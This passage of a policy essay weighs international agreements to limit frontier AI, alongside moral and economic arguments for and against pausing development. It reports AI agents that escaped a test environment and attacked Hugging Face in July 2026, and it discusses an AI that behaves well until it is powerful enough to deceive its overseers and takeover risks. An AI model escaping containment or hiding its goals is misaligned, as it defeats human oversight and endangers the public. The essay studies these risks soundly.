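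Later hosts gave less attention to such dangers. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration at a summit in New Delhi, which focused largely on the benefits of AI and access to it.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess evidence but may not prescribe policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and others, and the Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding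 rules. A later treaty could still use the panel as a model for the scientific council that Finke discussed.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, and binds only those that ratify. Parties must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies.

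The same treaty requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, though it does not name any. It excludes national defence, and it also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The only binding treaty on AI therefore leaves out most of the work that a limit on frontier research would cover.

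In September 2026, after the summer's escapes and break-ins, the leaders of Norway and Finland renewed their push for AI controls. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in," according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. Carney had his own proposal for a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The leaders and their aides saw the United States as reluctant to confront the risks.

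The president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed the resulting statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

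The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment by qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious idea is an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting, but the developer would not have to stop. Governments have agreed only to "explore" creating the institution. A standing body with access to test results could still notice danger sooner than an annual summit, and a later treaty could give it the power to halt a project.

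| Forum | Binding? | Does it limit research? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on autonomous weapons, since 2014 | Not so far | No, and a ban would cover weapons, not general-purpose AI |
| US-China understandings, 2024 and 2026 | No | No |
| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | No | Only through voluntary promises by companies |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for parties once in force | No, and it exempts most research |
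| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | No |

### Which agreements come first

No state has accepted an international limit on building more capable AI. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding in 27 countries, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't cap the models' size or ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further if Congress passed it. American chip controls come closest to a working limit, but the United States imposed them on a rival without accepting them itself.

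Governments have so far agreed to measures that demand little of them and need no inspection. They began with declarations of concern and scientific reports, then made a promise about nuclear weapons that no leader wanted to break. The incident channel came two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and it deals with the kind of accident that had just frightened people. The binding rules governments have accepted apply mainly to how people use AI, which fits the earlier finding that bans on harmful uses are easier to agree on than limits on research.

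Some observers think modest steps lead to larger ones. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials could make stability between the two countries more durable. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that starting with easier subjects such as farm trade could build trust, though he counted AI among the harder ones.

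The Cold War offers some support for this view. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and did not allow inspectors into each other's missile bases until a 1987 treaty. The Baruch Plan, a far more ambitious proposal made at the start of the Cold War, had failed.

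That sequence took nine years to get from a hotline to a limit on missiles. Governments may have less time with AI. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall nearly 20,000-fold in nine years, and a training run that now needs a huge data centre might then need only a few hundred chips. Early steps also do not always lead to limits. The CCW's members have talked about autonomous weapons for twelve years, and Russia still has not accepted the word "negotiate".

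Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A fairly small step they could take is to agree on a list of incidents that each country must report to the other. Unlike their promises about human control, a duty to report could sometimes be checked, because accidents such as the one at Hugging Face tend to become public.

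## Moral, economic and political arguments

Even if the United States and China kept an agreement and inspectors could check it, governments would still have to decide whether limiting AI research was worthwhile. That depends on what risks a company should be allowed to impose on strangers and what people would lose from delaying the research. Bans on misuse raise fewer of these questions because they don't restrict research.

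### Harm that nobody can undo

Engineers usually make a technology safe by trial and error. Scher and colleagues think this would fail with superintelligence, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn to make machines safe largely by watching them fail and correcting the fault.
2. A superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend could kill everyone or take power permanently, and then nobody could correct the fault.
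3. Developers should therefore not build one until they know it is safe.

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The best reply comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that people will trust an AI system with important tasks only after it has performed well on minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so trial and error would continue at low stakes.

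The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports this reply, since it hurt nobody and taught the industry a lot. But the agents broke out of the test environment, where low-stakes failures are supposed to stay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could recover even from that, but the reply is weakest against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", but nobody has solved it yet.

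### Who agreed to the risk

It is normally wrong to expose people to a serious chance of death without their agreement. If AI companies are doing this to everyone on Earth, they should stop until the public accepts the risk. The 2025 petition against superintelligence comes close to this argument, because one of its conditions for lifting the prohibition is "strong public buy-in". Amodei also writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI.

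However, people who would die during a delay have not agreed to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early superintelligence and the least to lose. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. A patient with an incurable cancer might reasonably want to take a chance on an early system, even if a healthy student might reasonably prefer to wait for a safer one.

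No policy could win everyone's consent, so a rule requiring unanimous consent would forbid both building superintelligence and delaying it. The consent argument is better as a case for letting the public, rather than a few companies, decide. It doesn't establish what the public should decide, and a vote in one country could not give consent for the rest of the world.

### When to stop, and what to do with the time

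A rule about releasing models comes too late if a company can cause a disaster by running one privately. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop development before anyone has a system that can automate AI research, because such a system might produce a far more capable successor within months. Miotti (2026) adds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that better chips and algorithms may soon make dangerous projects too small to monitor.

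Recent events make private use a more pressing concern. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now think their companies' most powerful internal models are too dangerous to release.

The main objection to stopping early is that researchers would have only weaker systems to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about human extinction, expects the fastest progress on safety to come once a fully capable system exists. In his model, safety research then advances very rapidly for a few weeks or months and fairly rapidly for about a year after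 that, before returns diminish. He therefore often favours developing the system quickly and pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

In Bostrom's model, the whole risk of an AI catastrophe comes at deployment. The model assumes that researchers can safely contain the system while they study it, but the July attack gives reason to doubt this. His advice would be much better if laboratories first showed that they could contain their models.

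Researchers also disagree about how much time they need. Amodei believes that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

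In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that AI's chance of causing disaster depends on how carefully developers build it. That is a reason to require care, but it does not show that developers already know how to be careful enough. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by six weeks.

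The time gained by a convention that slows AI development helps only if people use it well. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from progress in making it safe. A convention could restrain development without making it safer, so governments that limited AI training would also need to fund safety research and teach people to judge the results.

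### What a year of delay costs

The strongest moral argument against restraint is that delay would also cause deaths, from diseases that AI could have cured sooner. Amodei, who favours a slowdown, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, each year of delay postpones those cures by a year.

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die worldwide each day, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that building a superintelligence now would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If developers wait a year, 62 million people die who would otherwise have had an 80 per cent chance of being saved, an expected loss of about 50 million lives. But if safety research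 during that year reduces the risk of catastrophe, each percentage point of reduction saves about 82 million lives in expectation.

| Risk after a year of safety research | Expected lives saved by the lower risk | Expected lives lost by waiting | Net effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 412 million | 50 million | 362 million saved |
| 19% | 82 million | 50 million | 33 million saved |
| 19.5% | 41 million | 50 million | 8 million lost |
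| 20% | 0 | 50 million | 50 million lost |

Waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The starting risk makes little difference to this figure, which would be 0.7 points if the risk were 5 per cent and 0.4 points if it were 50 per cent. Whether to wait depends mainly on how much safer a year would make AI, which nobody has measured. If Amodei is right about what a year or two could achieve, a delay of that length is easily worthwhile. By the same calculation, waiting stops being worthwhile when another year would reduce the risk by less than this threshold.

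Slow clinical trials would not change the result much, because a year's delay would postpone every cure by a year however long the trials took. If AI would eventually prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even figure would fall by half. Faster economic growth would raise the figure, because waiting would then mean losing economic gains as well as lives.

Waiting looks more harmful in Bostrom's own models because he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. This gives the right average for remaining life but is more than three times the current death rate. A year's delay would then have to reduce the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. The assumption is more realistic for a delay of several decades, because the people alive today would grow old. Even with this assumption, the best delay in most of his examples is between a few months and a few years, and going ahead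 at once is best only in the least dangerous cases.

Under a permanent ban on superintelligence, people alive today would live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom estimates that they would live 1,400 more if AI could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On those figures, building a superintelligence raises life expectancy unless the risk of catastrophe exceeds 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent. Bostrom does not treat either number as a policy recommendation.

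These calculations count only people who are already alive. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and those lives count equally, a year's delay needs to reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points to be worthwhile. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people care about their children's happiness and do not want the world to end. Bostrom answered that people care about their parents too, which would favour less delay.

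Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probabilities. They are right that the 20 per cent is a guess. But governments still have to choose, and the calculation at least helps them see what they most need to find out. It also shows that Miotti cannot defend a short pause on this basis. He sees no technical solution in sight, and if waiting a year would not make AI any safer, the delay would only lead to more deaths. He has to argue for a ban that lasts until the prospects of a solution improve.

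### Freedom of inquiry

Scientists and officials often cannot predict which discoveries will be useful, so bans on knowledge may block valuable work while doing little to stop determined criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor develop this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

They give two American examples. The government once restricted exports of encryption software, sought guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations removed most of these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered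 only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from principle that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many reasonable people do not believe that AI might cause human extinction.

A supporter of restraint can answer that freedom to think and publish has never included freedom to run any experiment. In 1975, biologists accepted limits because a microbe could escape and infect someone outside the laboratory. Reasonable people can also object to being put in danger for the sake of someone else's research, so the principle also supports restraint.

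This answer works much better for a cap on large training runs than for the ban on research in MIRI's draft treaty. A training run uses a data centre and produces a working system, while the research ban would also cover teaching and publishing ideas. Governments could accept the cap and reject the research ban, but the cap would then weaken as algorithms improved.

### Resilience instead of limits

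Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments made society better able to withstand attacks and accidents than limited who can build AI. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended goals with disastrous results, as a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. Such limits, by contrast, would do definite harm by reducing competition and leaving many products dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all. Since better defences help wherever an attack comes from, they conclude that governments should improve those first.

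Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the early internet. Self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, making browsers and operating systems safer and repairing faults faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

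They compare misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out a collision. But astronomers could measure the asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas developers may have to build something very much like a superintelligence to learn whether one is dangerous.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenges several of Narayanan and Kapoor's other assumptions, including that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can control advanced AI without making its goals safe. Resilience also depends on someone being left to recover, so it is a good answer to fraud and cyberattacks but a much weaker one to a permanent loss of control.

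The July attack supports both sides here too, since Hugging Face contained it but OpenAI was slow to notice it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the American government has done little about it. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run.

Governments could fund better defences and limit training at the same time, so the two policies conflict less than they appear to in the debate. The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them because this spreads the ability to defend against attacks, while supporters of restraint fear their release because nobody can recall a model once it is released.

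### Surveillance and state power

The harm caused by delay, the value of free inquiry and doubts about the danger are all, to some extent, reasons to oppose any limit on AI research. Several other objections depend more on how governments write the rules.

One argument against these conventions is that enforcing them would give governments dangerous powers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect enforcement to require "increasingly draconian measures" as training needs less hardware, and Bostrom warns that a strong system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

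Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they consider the risk greater without it because governments could use advanced AI for propaganda and mass surveillance. That is plausible, but governments could already do a lot of both with today's models, which the treaty would let them keep.

Monitoring a few chip factories and large data centres threatens ordinary people very little, and much less than searching researchers' homes or scanning everyone's conversations with AI. A limit that relied on hardware and expired after a few years would avoid most of the danger, though governments might be tempted to add more intrusive checks. A duty to report misuse raises the same problem.

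### Who would profit from the rules

On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that testing and auditing have fixed costs that "big labs can absorb", while companies making many small, specialised models cannot.

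David Sacks objects partly to the level of the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the proposed rules would apply to models above 10^25 FLOP, although the leading models now take about 10^27. If the computation used for leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow a hundredfold in about three years. The threshold would therefore cover companies roughly three years behind the leaders, and more of them every year.

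In October, Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This is an objection to the bill's threshold, which Congress could address by raising the threshold regularly or by exempting small firms. But a higher threshold would miss smaller models that are dangerous in other ways, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

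Amodei had answered similar accusations in August. In a post quoted by Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, and that whether regulation helps big firms depends on its content. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days fits this description because it would mainly delay companies with the strongest models, but mandatory audits fit it less well.

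Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change the race's course. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the company currently winning. This is a reason for legislators to write the rules without relying on Anthropic's drafts, even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks's preferred alternative is product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them. Liability costs a careful small company little and gives every company a reason to avoid harm it might have to pay for. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be nobody left to sue.

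Even without audits, a limit on training can also protect the leading companies. MIRI's draft would allow existing models but forbid new ones of the same size, so OpenAI and Anthropic would keep products that no newcomer could match. Governments could tax the extra profits or require the companies to offer competitors access on fair terms.

### Who would decide for everyone else

Many governments would consider it unjust that MIRI's draft treaty puts the United States and China in charge of everyone else. India has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades partly because it regards the division between nuclear powers and other states as discriminatory.

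One defence of the arrangement is that other countries already have no vote on what American and Chinese companies build, although a catastrophe would affect them too. The limits would also fall mainly on the two countries with the largest AI industries.

Poorer countries might lose the most from a delay in AI development, because their people die younger and have more to gain from better medicine. Scher and colleagues suggest offering treaty members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A fairer treaty would guarantee that access and give other countries a vote on when to lift the limits, although more voters would slow decisions.

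### A sudden jump after a pause

Bostrom also warns that if governments stop companies from training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in capability. Society would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between, and the jump might be more dangerous than steady progress.

The figures from Gan and from Scher and colleagues show how large the jump might be. If computing capacity doubled every six months and the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, then over a two-year pause capacity would grow 16-fold and the computation needed would fall to a ninth. The combined effect would be equivalent to having 144 times as much computation.

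This is probably too high for most pauses, since companies forbidden to train larger models would have less reason to buy chips. Some opponents of a pause, such as wolajacy (2026) in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, even argue that investors would abandon AI, progress would slow to the pace of ordinary improvements in chips, and superintelligence might never arrive. If that happened, huge numbers of new chips would not pile up during the pause.

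Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production and research as well as training, and by raising the cap in steps, as Finke suggests. These measures would help only if the agreement ended as planned. If it collapsed because a member withdrew or cheated, every country could use its accumulated chips at once, when none trusted the others.
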